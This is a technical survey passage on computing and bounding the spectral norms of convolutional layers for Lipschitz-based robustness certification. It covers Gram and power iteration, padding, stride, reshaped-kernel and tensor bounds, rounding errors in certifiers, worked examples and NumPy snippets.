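Gram iteration's advantage is smaller than the step counts suggest. On these matrices, a power step takes about 4 million multiplications and a typical Gram step about a billion, so twelve Gram steps take about as much arithmetic as 3,000 power steps. However, graphics processors run large matrix products much more efficiently than products with a single vector, which favours Gram iteration.

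The published timings for single matrices are hard to trust. One table lists a time of 4 milliseconds for ten Gram steps on a 50,000 by 50,000 matrix. That would require about 3 × 10¹⁷ multiplications per second, thousands of times more than the graphics card could perform. The timer probably stopped before the card had finished.

Times for whole training runs are less prone to this mistake. The same paper reports times for training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with and without a penalty on layer norms above 1. One pass through the training data took 11.4 seconds without the penalty. With the penalty, it took 31.9 seconds using Gram iteration, 95 seconds using power iteration on the convolutions and 6,750 seconds using the exact decomposition. Test accuracy was 93.5% with Gram iteration and 93.3% without the penalty.

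### Memory, and bounds that avoid the matrix

Gram iteration needs the matrix itself, while power iteration only has to multiply vectors by it. For a layer with 64 input channels and 64 output channels on a 56 by 56 image, power iteration stores little more than one 64-channel image, about 200,000 numbers, while Gram iteration stores all 12.8 million complex numbers of the frequency responses. Training takes more memory because the software has to keep intermediate results to compute the gradient. For all the convolutions of ResNet18 on 224 by 224 images, six Gram steps took 9.8 gigabytes with automatic differentiation and 4.3 gigabytes with an explicit formula for the gradient.

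Delattre and colleagues avoid the Fourier transform by running Gram iteration on the kernel. They convolve the kernel with a flipped copy of itself and sum the results over the output channels, instead of multiplying the layer matrix by its transpose. They also replace the Frobenius norm with the largest sum of absolute values along a row, which is another upper bound on the spectral norm. The resulting bound is valid for zero padding.

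For the kernel (1, 1, 1), the first step gives (1, 2, 3, 2, 1). Its entries add up to 9, so the bound is √9 = 3. The exact norm on four pixels is 2.62, but further steps don't lower the bound because the calculation ignores the border. The difference shrinks as the image grows. Memory use is again a disadvantage, since each step nearly doubles the kernel's width. A 3 by 3 kernel becomes 129 by 129 after six steps.

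Delattre and colleagues tested this version on random 3 by 3 kernels with up to 32 channels and 32 by 32 images, small enough to build the full layer matrix and compute its norm directly. Six Gram steps on the kernel gave the most accurate results, while 100 rounds of power iteration still fell below the true norm. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* had used estimates from 100 rounds of power iteration as its reference values for zero padding, so those values may be slightly low.

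Another approach is to accept a small chance of error. *On Upper Bounds for the Matrix Spectral Norm* (Naumov, Rakhuba and colleagues, 2025) studies bounds that only require applying the matrix W to random vectors. If x has independent standard normal entries, then θ‖Wx‖ is below the spectral norm with probability at most 0.8/θ. A 1% risk therefore requires θ = 80. Taking the largest result from three independent random vectors reduces the required θ to 3.7. The paper's own estimator combines a power-iteration step with an independent random probe and uses three matrix-vector products.

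These estimators would work with any padding and stride, but they are probably too loose for convolutions. For a random x, ‖Wx‖ is typically close to the Frobenius norm of the layer matrix, which grows with the side length of the image, while the spectral norm hardly changes. A 3 by 3 kernel of ones on a 224 by 224 image with circular padding gives a layer matrix with a spectral norm of 9 and a Frobenius norm of 672. The random probe would typically make the bound more than 70 times too high.

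### Rounding errors

The proof for Gram iteration assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds nearly every result. If the computed bound is within one part in a billion of the norm, a rounding error of that size can push the bound below the norm. This hardly matters for inspecting a model, but a strict certificate has to account for it.

Mistakes in handling very small numbers can do much more damage. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found a bug in the normalization step of an existing certifier that used power iteration. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which left the network's predictions essentially unchanged but made the certifier compute far too small a Lipschitz constant. It then certified 98.42% of 10,000 handwritten digits as correctly classified and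 safe from perturbations of norm 1.58. For 8,682 of the certified images, they found perturbations within that distance that changed the classification. They also found that floating-point rounding alone could make the certifier compute a Lipschitz constant of zero when the weights were tiny.

Their replacement uses Gram iteration with exact fractions. To stop the fractions from growing without limit, the program cuts each entry to 16 decimal places and adds the resulting error back into the bound. If T is the shortened matrix and E the part cut off, then

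‖T + E‖ ≤ ‖T‖ + ‖E‖ ≤ ‖T‖ + ‖E‖_F

The program also rounds every square root upwards. It is written in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code, and its proof takes two standard facts about matrix norms as axioms. On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, the program certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified method, so computing the norms safely made almost no difference.

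Exact fractions are slow, so Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, runs the matrix products in ordinary double precision and adds an upper limit on their rounding error at each step. For sums of 3,072 products, the main part of this limit is about 3 × 10⁻¹³ times the squared Frobenius norm. Computing all the norms of a CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds on a laptop, compared with tens of hours using fractions, and the two methods' bounds agreed to within 4 parts in 10¹¹ for each layer. Murray verified the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but not the Python program that implements it.

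Both certifiers handle only fully connected networks. Murray expects the theory to extend to zero-padded convolutions once safe bounds on their norms are available. A program that uses frequency responses would also have to bound the rounding error of the Fourier transform.

Even an exact Lipschitz constant describes the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its calculations. Rounding can change an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network as executed has no Lipschitz constant. For ordinarily trained networks in single precision, Murray found that the verified program produced false certificates only at radii of about 10⁻⁶ or less.

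An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled its effect in the output layer. The Lipschitz bound stayed the same, but rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, yet 24 of the 9,549 certificates at radius 0.3 were false. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

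Murray's certifier guards against this by subtracting a bound on the network's rounding error from the margin before comparing the margin with the Lipschitz bound. It rejected all the false certificates. The subtraction lowered the share of certified images only from 95.74% to 95.50% on the unmodified digit network, but from 46.1% to 18.9% on CIFAR-10. Tightening the rounding bound with measurements from a double-precision run of the network raised the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0%.

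*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed for certification, notes that a recent design called LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic to reduce computation while keeping its layers within their norm limits. The validity of its Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout training as well as in the final check.

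## How padding, stride and image size change the norm

The Fourier formula gives the exact norm of a layer with circular padding and a stride of 1. Most layers pad with zeros instead, and some use a stride of 2. For these layers, the formula can give a number below the true norm, which is not a valid upper bound, or a number almost twice the true norm.

### When zero padding gives the larger norm

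The kernel (1, 0, −1) subtracts each pixel's right neighbour from its left neighbour. Its frequency response has absolute value 2|sin(t)| at frequency t. This peaks at 2 when t = π/2, the frequency of a wave that repeats every four pixels. That wave doesn't fit on a row of six pixels with joined ends. The nearest frequencies that do fit are π/3 and 2π/3, so the circular norm is 2 sin(π/3) ≈ 1.732.

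With zero padding, the pattern doesn't have to match up at the ends. The layer turns the row (1, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0), which has norm 3, into (0, 3, 0, −4, 0, 2), which has norm 5.385. That stretch of 1.795 is already more than the circular norm. The exact zero-padded norm is 2 cos(π/7) = 1.802.

Yi proved that the zero-padded norm never exceeds the peak of the frequency response over all frequencies, including those between the grid points. To see why, place the row of pixels x in an endless row of zeros. Its Fourier transform X(t) then has a value at every frequency t, and squared norms become averages over all t:

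‖x‖² = average of |X(t)|²

‖full output‖² = average of |R(t)|² · |X(t)|² ≤ peak² · ‖x‖²

The zero-padded layer keeps only the outputs at the original positions, and discarding the rest can't raise the norm. With several channels, R(t) is a matrix, and its spectral norm replaces |R(t)|.

The circular norm can't exceed the peak either, because it is the largest response at a limited set of frequencies. But neither norm is a limit for the other, as the kernel (1, 0, −1) shows:

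| Pixels n | Circular norm | Zero-padded norm | Circular norm on n + 1 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.732 | 1.802 | 1.950 |
| 7 | 1.950 | 1.848 | 2.000 |
| 8 | 2.000 | 1.879 | 1.970 |
| 10 | 1.902 | 1.919 | 1.980 |
| 50 | 1.9961 | 1.9962 | 1.9991 |

Both norms approach the peak of 2 as the row gets longer. This convergence is a classical result about Toeplitz matrices. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses it to approximate the norm of zero-padded layers when the image is much larger than the kernel.

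The approximation can be poor for small images. Yi generated random kernels with 8 input and 8 output channels and compared the circular norm with the exact zero-padded one:

| Kernel | Average error, 10 by 10 image | Average error, 20 by 20 image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 5.6% | not reported |
| 5 by 5 | 16.1% | 4.3% |
| 7 by 7 | 31.4% | 8.4% |
| 9 by 9 | 51.9% | 13.7% |

These are absolute errors, so they don't show which norm was larger. The circular norm was probably larger in most cases, since zero padding removes weights near the border. Yi's own method, which interpolates between the circular singular values, reduced the error on the 10 by 10 image to 0.9% for the smallest kernel and 11.3% for the largest. The result is an estimate and can be too high or too low.

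The same pattern appears in ResNet18. Singla and Feizi report norms for circular padding, while *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) lists values that fit zero padding. The circular norms are higher for all thirteen 3 by 3 layers with stride 1. They are at most 1% higher in the early layers, which process images of 56 by 56 or 28 by 28 pixels, about 2% higher at 14 by 14, and 8 to 10% higher at 7 by 7.

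### Computing the norm on a slightly larger grid

The simplest way to get a valid bound for zero padding is to apply the Fourier formula to a larger image. Suppose the layer adds p zeros on each side of a row of n pixels. If we instead put p zeros only at the end of the row and then join the ends, a window that extends past either end of the original row covers these zeros. The circular convolution on n + p pixels therefore produces all the outputs of the zero-padded layer.

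Deleting some rows and columns of the larger circular matrix gives the zero-padded layer matrix. Deleting columns restricts the input and deleting rows discards part of the output, so neither can raise the norm. The norm of the larger circular matrix is therefore an upper bound on the zero-padded norm. For (1, 0, −1) on six pixels, this bound is the 1.950 in the first row's last column.

For an image, the added zeros form a strip along the right edge and another along the bottom. The code changes in one place:

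```
R = np.fft.fft2(kernel, (n + p, n + p), axes=(2, 3))
```

With a 3 by 3 kernel and a border of one zero, the larger grid has 0.9% more frequencies for a 224 by 224 image and 31% more for a 7 by 7 image. A layer without padding doesn't need the larger grid. Its windows never leave the image, so its matrix consists of rows from the circular matrix for the same image size.

The argument also applies to designing layers. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) surrounds the image with zeros, applies a norm-preserving circular convolution and crops the result to the original size. Cropping slightly reduces the norm, but the layer's Lipschitz constant stays at or below 1, so the certificates remain valid. On ImageNet, the network keeps the extra border because it contains useful information.

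### Correcting for the gaps between frequencies

A second approach is to bound the peak itself. The response of a small kernel can't change much between neighbouring grid frequencies, so the largest value on the grid, multiplied by a factor slightly above 1, covers every frequency. Delattre and colleagues give this factor for use with Gram iteration:

(1 / (1 − a))^(2^−t), with a = 2^t · ⌊k/2⌋ / n

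Here k is the width of the kernel, ⌊k/2⌋ is half of it rounded down, and n is the number of grid points in each direction. The number t is 1 for the frequency response itself and goes up by one with each Gram step, so t = 5 means four steps. For k = 3, n = 224 and t = 5:

a = 32 / 224 = 1/7

factor = (7/6)^(1/32) = 1.005

This factor is correct for one-dimensional signals, but for images it must be squared, which gives about 1.010. The factor comes from a theorem in *Bounding Multivariate Trigonometric Polynomials with Applications to Filter Bank Design* (Pfister and Bresler, 2018). If a sum of waves has frequencies up to some degree in each of d directions and is sampled at N points per direction, its peak is at most (1 − 2 · degree / N)^(−d/2) times its largest sample. A kernel of width 3 has degree 1, and each Gram step doubles the degree. The proof by Delattre and colleagues omits the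 2 in front of the degree, which makes the exponent for images too small.

The published bound fails for the 3 by 3 kernel with rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). The absolute value of this kernel's response is 4|sin(t₁) sin(t₂)|, where t₁ and t₂ are the vertical and horizontal frequencies. Its largest value on a 6 by 6 grid is 3. With t = 1, the published factor is 1.225, so the bound would be 3.67. But the norm on an 8 by 8 image with circular padding is 4. Squaring the factor gives a valid bound of 4.5.

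For an even number of grid points, Pfister and Bresler quote a tighter one-dimensional factor by Ehlich and Zeller:

1 / cos(π · degree / N)

Applying the one-dimensional factor once in each direction gives its square as the factor for images. In the counterexample, multiplying 3 by this factor gives exactly 4. The same factor works for any number of Gram steps if it is based on the original response, because each Gram bound is at least as large as the norm at its own grid frequency. The largest Gram bound times the factor is therefore at least as large as the peak.

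The peak doesn't depend on the size of the image, so the grid doesn't have to match the image either. Delattre and colleagues use their factor this way to let a small grid stand in for a large image. The table shows the factors for a 3 by 3 kernel, with t = 5 for the first two:

| Grid | Matrices to process | Published factor | Published factor, squared | Cosine factor for images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
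| 32 by 32 | 1,024 | grid too small | grid too small | 1.0097 |
| 64 by 64 | 4,096 | 1.0219 | 1.0443 | 1.0024 |
| 112 by 112 | 12,544 | 1.0106 | 1.0213 | 1.0008 |
| 224 by 224 | 50,176 | 1.0048 | 1.0097 | 1.0002 |

With the cosine factor, a 32 by 32 grid loses less than 1% in accuracy and covers images of any size, with either kind of padding.

Running Gram iteration on the kernel avoids the grid. Because the calculation ignores the border, the resulting bound converges to the peak, not to the norm of the zero-padded layer as Delattre and colleagues state. For (1, 0, −1) on six pixels, the peak is 11% above the zero-padded norm.

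### Stride

A layer with a stride of 2 computes every second output pixel in each direction, a quarter of the total. Dropping outputs can't raise the norm, so the norm for stride 1 is a valid bound for any stride. This bound is often higher than the actual norm, but the Fourier formula doesn't directly give the actual norm. At every second pixel, waves of frequency t and t + π have the same values, so the layer no longer acts on each frequency separately.

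The solution is to regroup the pixels. For a one-dimensional kernel (a, b, c) with stride 2, the output at position j is

a · x(2j − 1) + b · x(2j) + c · x(2j + 1)

The weight b always multiplies an even-numbered pixel, while a and c always multiply odd-numbered ones. If the even pixels form one input channel and the odd pixels another, the stride-2 convolution becomes an ordinary convolution with stride 1 on a row half as long. Its filter has the single weight b on the even channel and the weights a and c on the odd channel.

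For the kernel (1, 1, 1) with circular padding and stride 2, the frequency response is a matrix with one row and two columns, 1 and 1 + e^(−it). Its norm is largest at t = 0, where it equals √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.236, compared with 3 for stride 1. The input (1, 2, 1, 2) attains this value. Both outputs are 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, so the norm grows from √10 to √50, a factor of √5 ≈ 2.236.

In two dimensions, a stride of s turns each input channel into s² smaller ones. The first layer of ResNet18 has a 7 by 7 kernel, three input channels and a stride of 2. Adding a row and a column of zeros to the kernel makes it 8 by 8, and regrouping then gives a 4 by 4 kernel with 12 input channels. In NumPy:

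```
c_out, c_in, h, w = kernel.shape
K = np.pad(kernel, ((0, 0), (0, 0), (0, -h % s), (0, -w % s)))
H, W = K.shape[2] // s, K.shape[3] // s
Q = K.reshape(c_out, c_in, H, s, W, s).transpose(0, 1, 3, 5, 2, 4)
Q = Q.reshape(c_out, c_in * s * s, H, W)
```

If n is divisible by s, applying the Fourier formula to Q on an n/s by n/s grid gives the exact norm of the strided layer with circular padding. For zero padding, the side length of the joined image must again be increased by p pixels, then rounded up to a multiple of s. The first layer of ResNet18 has stride 2 and adds three zeros at each edge of a 224 by 224 image, so the joined image needs a side length of at least 227. Rounding up to 228 gives a 114 by 114 grid.

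Several groups have used this regrouping. *Take it in your stride* (2017) showed that any network with strided convolutions has an equivalent without them. *LEAN* (2020), a method for removing less important parts of a network, computed the norm of stride-2 layers by splitting the image and kernel into four parts. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) still reported that no practical algorithm was known for listing all the singular values of a strided layer, and used power iteration to find the largest and smallest. Senderovich and colleagues published such an algorithm a year later. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) uses the same regrouping to bound whole networks that include strided layers, and Grishina and colleagues combine it with a bound that requires only the kernel.

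Ignoring the stride makes a large difference in ResNet18. Singla and Feizi state that their analysis assumes a stride of 1, so their exact norm of 15.92 for the first layer describes a layer that computes all the outputs. At the true stride of 2, Grishina and colleagues give a norm of 8.2. Three later layers also have 3 by 3 kernels and a stride of 2:

| Kernel | Norm if treated as stride 1 | Norm at stride 2 | Ratio |
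|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 | 15.92 | 8.2 | 1.94 |
| 128 × 64 × 3 × 3 | 4.71 | 2.8 | 1.68 |
| 256 × 128 × 3 × 3 | 7.39 | 3.95 | 1.87 |
| 512 × 256 × 3 × 3 | 9.99 | 5.53 | 1.81 |

The four ratios multiply to 11, so ignoring the stride would make the product of these layers' norms about 11 times too high. The padding may account for a small part of the difference.

With circular padding, the ratio can't exceed the stride. The outputs of the stride-1 layer form s² interleaved grids, and the strided layer would produce each of them from a shifted copy of the image. If W₁ and W_s are the two layer matrices, the squared norms of the grids add up to

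‖W₁x‖² ≤ s² · ‖W_s‖² · ‖x‖²

The first layer's ratio of 1.94 is close to this limit of 2. The pattern it amplifies most is probably smooth, so all four grids receive a similar share of the output. For random 3 by 3 kernels with 64 input and output channels, Grishina and colleagues found norms of 49.35 at stride 1 and 38.14 at stride 2, a ratio of only 1.29.

The ratio can also be 1. The kernel (1, 0, −1) has a peak response of 2 at either stride, because the row 0, 1, 0, −1 produces all its nonzero outputs at even positions. Stride doesn't change the norm of a 1 by 1 kernel either, because the layer only skips some pixels.

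If the stride is at least as large as the kernel, the windows don't overlap. The regrouped kernel is then 1 by 1 and has the same norm as the ordinary reshaped kernel, so the common shortcut is exact if at least one window lies entirely inside the image.

### Matching the method to the layer

The following table applies to layers with stride 1, and to strided layers after regrouping. Power iteration can use the layer's own stride directly.

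| Method | Circular padding | Zero padding |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier formula, grid the size of the image | exact | can be too low |
| Fourier formula, grid enlarged by the padding | can be too low | upper bound |
| Gram iteration on the frequency responses, grid the size of the image | upper bound | can be too low |
| Either method, multiplied by a valid correction factor | upper bound | upper bound |
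| Gram iteration on the kernel | upper bound | upper bound |
| Power iteration | approaches the norm from below | approaches the norm from below |

None of these upper bounds covers padding that copies pixels from the image. For example, the kernel (1, 0, 0) shifts a row by one pixel, and its frequency response has absolute value 1 everywhere. If the layer fills the empty position with a copy of the first pixel, that pixel appears twice in the output, and the norm rises to √2.

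Using the circular norm for the zero-padded kernel (1, 0, −1) on six pixels would make a certified radius 4% too large. The radius can also be too large when a network with circular padding receives images of a new size, because the kernel's norm rises from 1.732 on six pixels to 2 on eight. An upper bound on the peak of the kernel's frequency response is valid in both cases.

Padding and stride also matter for layers designed to preserve the norm. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* points out that the proofs for an earlier design, SOC, assume circular padding, while its code pads with zeros. With this mismatch, the norm still can't exceed 1 if the response is at most 1 at all frequencies, but it might if the design controls only the grid frequencies. The paper checks its own layers for such mismatches by computing singular values directly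 for the padding and stride in use, and by running 418 tests on the convolutions.

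## Bounds that need only the kernel, whatever the image size

The same kernel weights produce a different layer matrix for each image size and stride, as Runkel, Etmann and colleagues (2021) point out in *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization*. Some bounds use only the kernel, so they cover every image size. Most of them need no Fourier transform, but they are usually less accurate than a calculation with the frequency response.

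### The reshaping shortcut

Yoshida and Miyato introduced the shortcut of using the norm of the kernel reshaped into a matrix with c_out rows and c_in · h · w columns in 2017, and Miyato and colleagues popularized it a year later for training image generators. These methods estimate the norm by power iteration, as Singla and Feizi describe. Because the weights change little between training steps, one iteration per step is enough if it starts from the previous step's vectors.

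For the kernel (1, 1, 1), the reshaped matrix is a single row with norm √3 ≈ 1.732, but the layer's norm with circular padding is 3. The norms differ because the reshaped matrix computes only one output position, while each input pixel affects up to h · w positions.

The norm of part of a matrix can't exceed the norm of the whole. The shortcut therefore never overestimates the norm of a layer with stride 1, if at least one window fits inside the image. For the sixteen 3 by 3 layers of ResNet18, treated as having stride 1, the measurements of Singla and Feizi imply that the shortcut's estimate is too low by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7.

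The reshaped matrix also gives little information about the rest of the spectrum, since it has far fewer singular values than the layer matrix, as van Betteray and colleagues note. With 64 input and output channels and a 3 by 3 window, the reshaped matrix has 64 singular values, while the layer matrix for a 56 by 56 image has 200,704.

Recent papers still do not clearly distinguish the kernel from the layer matrix. Luo and colleagues write that the largest singular value of a convolutional layer's "parameter matrix" is its operator norm, which is true of the layer matrix but not of the reshaped kernel. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* states that a convolution's norm is approximately the spectral norm of its kernel, but its argument supports this only if the kernel's norm means the peak of the frequency response. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid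 Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* runs power iteration on the convolution itself but credits Miyato and colleagues, who ran it on the reshaped kernel.

### Turning the shortcut into a bound

Multiplying the shortcut by √(hw) makes it a valid upper bound. Let T be the reshaped kernel, with the matrices W_y for the window positions placed side by side. For a wave of frequency t with channel amplitudes v:

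R(t)v = sum over y of W_y · e^(i t·y) v = T · (all the vectors e^(i t·y) v, stacked)

‖stacked vector‖² = sum over y of |e^(i t·y)|² · ‖v‖² = hw · ‖v‖²

‖R(t)‖ ≤ √(hw) · ‖T‖

The middle line uses the fact that every factor e^(i t·y) has absolute value 1. The last line holds at every frequency, so it limits the peak of the frequency response and covers both circular and zero padding. Singla and Feizi proved the bound for circular padding, and Yi extended it to zero padding. Combined with the previous argument, this gives a range for the layer's norm:

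‖T‖ ≤ layer's norm ≤ √(hw) · ‖T‖

For the kernel (1, 1, 1), the upper bound is √3 · √3 = 3, which is exact. The earlier layer with two input and two output channels, whose kernels were (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1), has norm 4. Its reshaped kernel has norm √8 ≈ 2.83, so the bound is √3 · √8 ≈ 4.90, which is too high. The input window that the reshaped kernel amplifies most is zero at the middle pixel, and a wave can't match this pattern because it has the same strength at every position.

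Zero-weight positions in the window make the bound unnecessarily high. For the kernel (1, 0, −1), the bound is √3 · √2 ≈ 2.45, although the peak response is 2. Leaving out the zero-weight position shortens the stacked vector and lowers the bound to √2 · √2 = 2. The same correction works for dilated kernels, which have regular gaps between their weights, if the software stores those gaps as zeros.

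### Four ways to reshape the kernel

The window's height and width don't both have to go into the columns. Singla and Feizi show that four arrangements give valid bounds with the same factor √(hw). The table lists them with their results for the first layer of ResNet18, whose norm at stride 1 is 15.92:

| Rows | Columns | Matrix size | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| output channel | input channel, height, width | 64 × 147 | 28.89 |
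| output channel, height, width | input channel | 3,136 × 3 | 77.31 |
| output channel, height | input channel, width | 448 × 21 | 47.29 |
| output channel, width | input channel, height | 448 × 21 | 46.37 |

The proof changes only slightly if height goes into the rows and width into the columns. The vertical phase factors then multiply the matrix from the left and contribute √h, while the horizontal ones multiply it from the right and contribute √w. The product is again √(hw).

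Since all four results are upper bounds, so is the smallest. In NumPy:

```
def reshaped_norm(rows, cols):
    size = np.prod([kernel.shape[i] for i in rows])
    return np.linalg.norm(kernel.transpose(rows + cols).reshape(size, -1), 2)

shapes = [((0,), (1, 2, 3)), ((0, 2, 3), (1,)), ((0, 2), (1, 3)), ((0, 3), (1, 2))]
h, w = kernel.shape[2:]
bound = np.sqrt(h * w) * min(reshaped_norm(r, c) for r, c in shapes)
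```

The bound depends on how the kernel's weights are arranged. The 2 by 2 kernel with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has norm 2 when its four weights are arranged as a single row, so the bound is 4. It has norm √2 as a 2 by 2 matrix, so the bound is 2.83, which equals the peak response.

For random kernels, the arrangement closest to a square gives the smallest bound. A matrix with p rows and q columns of independent standard normal numbers has a spectral norm of about √p + √q. All four arrangements contain the same number of weights, so pq is fixed and the sum is smallest when p = q. With 64 input and output channels and a 7 by 7 window, the usual 64 × 3,136 matrix should give a bound of about 7 · (8 + 56) = 448, and the 448 × 448 matrices about 296. Singla and Feizi measured 445 for the first and 296 and 297 for the square matrices.

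With trained kernels, it is harder to predict which arrangement will give the smallest bound. The usual arrangement gives the smallest bound for six of the seventeen ResNet18 layers with a window larger than 1 by 1, and each of the other three arrangements does so for three or four layers.

### The tensor norm

Grishina and colleagues obtain a tighter bound by keeping the kernel's four dimensions separate. The spectral norm of a matrix A is the largest value of |aᵀAb| over vectors a and b of length 1. They apply the same definition to the kernel as a tensor, an array with more than two dimensions. For vectors a, b, p and q, let

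K(a, b, p, q) = sum over all weights of K[o, i, y₁, y₂] · a_o · b_i · p_y₁ · q_y₂

The tensor norm ‖K‖_σ is the largest absolute value of this sum over complex vectors of length 1. Multiplying it by √(hw) gives a bound on the layer's norm.

The proof relies on the fact that the phase factor of a wave splits into a vertical and a horizontal part. Let z₁ be the vector of the h vertical factors and z₂ the vector of the w horizontal ones. Their lengths are √h and √w, so

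‖R(t)‖ = largest |K(a, b, z₁, z₂)| over a and b of length 1

= √(hw) · largest |K(a, b, z₁/√h, z₂/√w)|

≤ √(hw) · ‖K‖_σ

The inequality is the only source of error. It allows p and q to be any vectors of length 1, while a wave's phase factors all have the same absolute value. Reshaping the kernel loosens the bound further, because it also allows vectors that aren't products of separate channel, height and width vectors. The tensor norm therefore never exceeds the norm of any reshaped kernel:

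‖K‖_σ ≤ ‖T‖ ≤ layer's norm ≤ √(hw) · ‖K‖_σ

The bound is at most √(hw) times the layer's norm, and it is exact for a 1 by 1 kernel. For a strided layer, the same argument applies to the regrouped kernel, which has a smaller window and therefore a smaller factor.

The tensor bound can be strictly smaller than the bounds from all four reshapings. Consider a layer with three input channels, three output channels and a window of two pixels. Output 1 adds the first pixel of input 1 to the second pixel of input 2. Output 2 copies the first pixel of input 3, and output 3 copies the second. The tensor norm is 1, so the tensor bound is √2, which equals the layer's norm. Every reshaped matrix has norm √2, which gives a bound of 2.

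### When the computed tensor norm is too low

Grishina and colleagues compute the tensor norm with the higher-order power method. It starts from random vectors and improves one at a time while holding the other three fixed:

```
for _ in range(rounds):
    a = np.einsum('oihw,i,h,w->o', kernel, b, p, q).conj(); a /= np.linalg.norm(a)
    b = np.einsum('oihw,o,h,w->i', kernel, a, p, q).conj(); b /= np.linalg.norm(b)
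    p = np.einsum('oihw,o,i,w->h', kernel, a, b, q).conj(); p /= np.linalg.norm(p)
    q = np.einsum('oihw,o,i,h->w', kernel, a, b, p).conj(); q /= np.linalg.norm(q)
norm = abs(np.einsum('oihw,o,i,h,w->', kernel, a, b, p, q))
```

Each update takes about as many operations as the kernel has weights and never lowers the result. But the result is the value of K for one choice of vectors, so it cannot exceed the tensor norm. It gives a certified upper bound only if the method has found the global maximum.

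More rounds don't always help, because the method can stop at a local maximum. Take a layer with two channels and a two-pixel window. The layer doubles the first pixel of channel 1 and copies the second pixel of channel 2. Its norm is 2, and the correct tensor bound is √2 · 2 ≈ 2.83. If the method starts with most of its weight on channel 2 and the second pixel, it settles there and returns 1. The computed value is then 1.41, which is below the layer's norm and so isn't a valid bound. With random complex starting vectors, roughly one run in seven ends this way. Ordinary power iteration on a matrix almost never gets stuck like this.

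Grishina and colleagues recommend several restarts if no good starting vectors are available. In this example, keeping the best of five independent runs reduces the risk of failure to less than 1 in 10,000, but for a trained kernel the chance of missing the maximum is unknown. In their published comparisons, no tensor bound is below the reference norm, so the problem may be rare in practice. A strict certificate can instead use the reshaped matrices. The largest ones in ResNet18 have 2.4 million entries, few enough for a direct singular value decomposition. Gram iteration is another option because it approaches their norms from above.

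Power iteration on the reshaped matrices can again slightly underestimate their norms. For one random kernel, Grishina and colleagues obtained a four-reshaping bound of 89.98 after 150 iterations, below their reference norm of 90.12.

The starting vectors must also be complex. If they and the kernel are real, every later vector is real too, and the maximum over real vectors can be smaller. For example, suppose W₁ is the 2 by 2 identity matrix and W₂ is a quarter turn, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Any combination pW₁ + qW₂ with real p and q and p² + q² = 1 is a rotation, so the real maximum is 1 and the supposed bound is √2. But on a row of four pixels with joined ends, the layer's norm is 2. Grishina and colleagues give a two-dimensional example where real vectors lead to a bound of 4 for a layer with norm 8.

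### The Toeplitz bound

Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021), in *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*, treat each output channel separately. Let R_oi(t) be the frequency response from input channel i to output channel o. Their bound is

√( sum over o of [ largest value over t of the sum over i of |R_oi(t)|² ] )

The expression in square brackets is the squared peak response of one output channel. The outer sum combines the channels. If W_o is the part of the layer matrix that computes channel o, then

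‖Wx‖² = sum over o of ‖W_o x‖² ≤ (sum over o of ‖W_o‖²) · ‖x‖²

This bound is exact only if a single input is the worst case for every output channel. For a 1 by 1 kernel that copies 64 channels unchanged, each channel has norm 1 and so does the layer, but the bound is √64 = 8. In general, the bound can exceed the peak response by a factor of up to √c_out. Its error therefore depends mainly on the number of channels, while the error of the reshaped bounds depends on the window size. For the layer with two channels and norm 4, the bound is √20 ≈ 4.47, better than the 4.90 from reshaping.

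With one output channel, the outer sum has a single term and the bound equals the peak response. With one input channel, the bound can still be too high, because different output channels may peak at different frequencies. For example, if one output has the kernel (1, 1, 1) and another has (−1, 1, −1), each response peaks at 3 and the bound is √18 ≈ 4.24. The sum of their squared responses peaks at 10, so the layer's norm is √10 ≈ 3.16. Araujo and colleagues have a separate theorem for a single stack of channels that takes the maximum after adding the squared responses, and it gives the correct norm here. Swapping the input and output channels, which doesn't change the norm, gives the same result.

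The method finds the peaks by evaluating the response on a small grid. For a 3 by 3 kernel, it uses 10 points in each direction, which requires a correction factor of 1.25 to guarantee an upper bound. On 20 kernels from a trained model, the average ratio of the computed bound to the exact norm was 0.992 for size 1 × 3 × 3 and 0.984 for size 32 × 3 × 3. The test seems to omit the correction factor, because a valid upper bound can't give a ratio below 1. Both sizes also have only one input or one output channel, so the test didn't cover the case where the bound is loose.

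In the same test, the Fourier formula gives only 0.43 and 0.67 of the true norm. These low values are probably due to a mistake in the test, since *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* found differences of less than 1% between that formula and power iteration with zero padding on ResNet18.

Layers with one input or one output channel also have simpler bounds. For a single filter, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* shows that the absolute value of the sum of the weights is a singular value of the layer with circular padding, so the norm is at least that large. The norm is at most the sum of the weights' absolute values, because the phase factors only rotate the weights before they are added. If all the weights are positive, as in (1, 1, 1), the two bounds are equal and give the exact norm. For (−1, 2, −1), the bounds are 0 and 4, and the peak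 response is 4.

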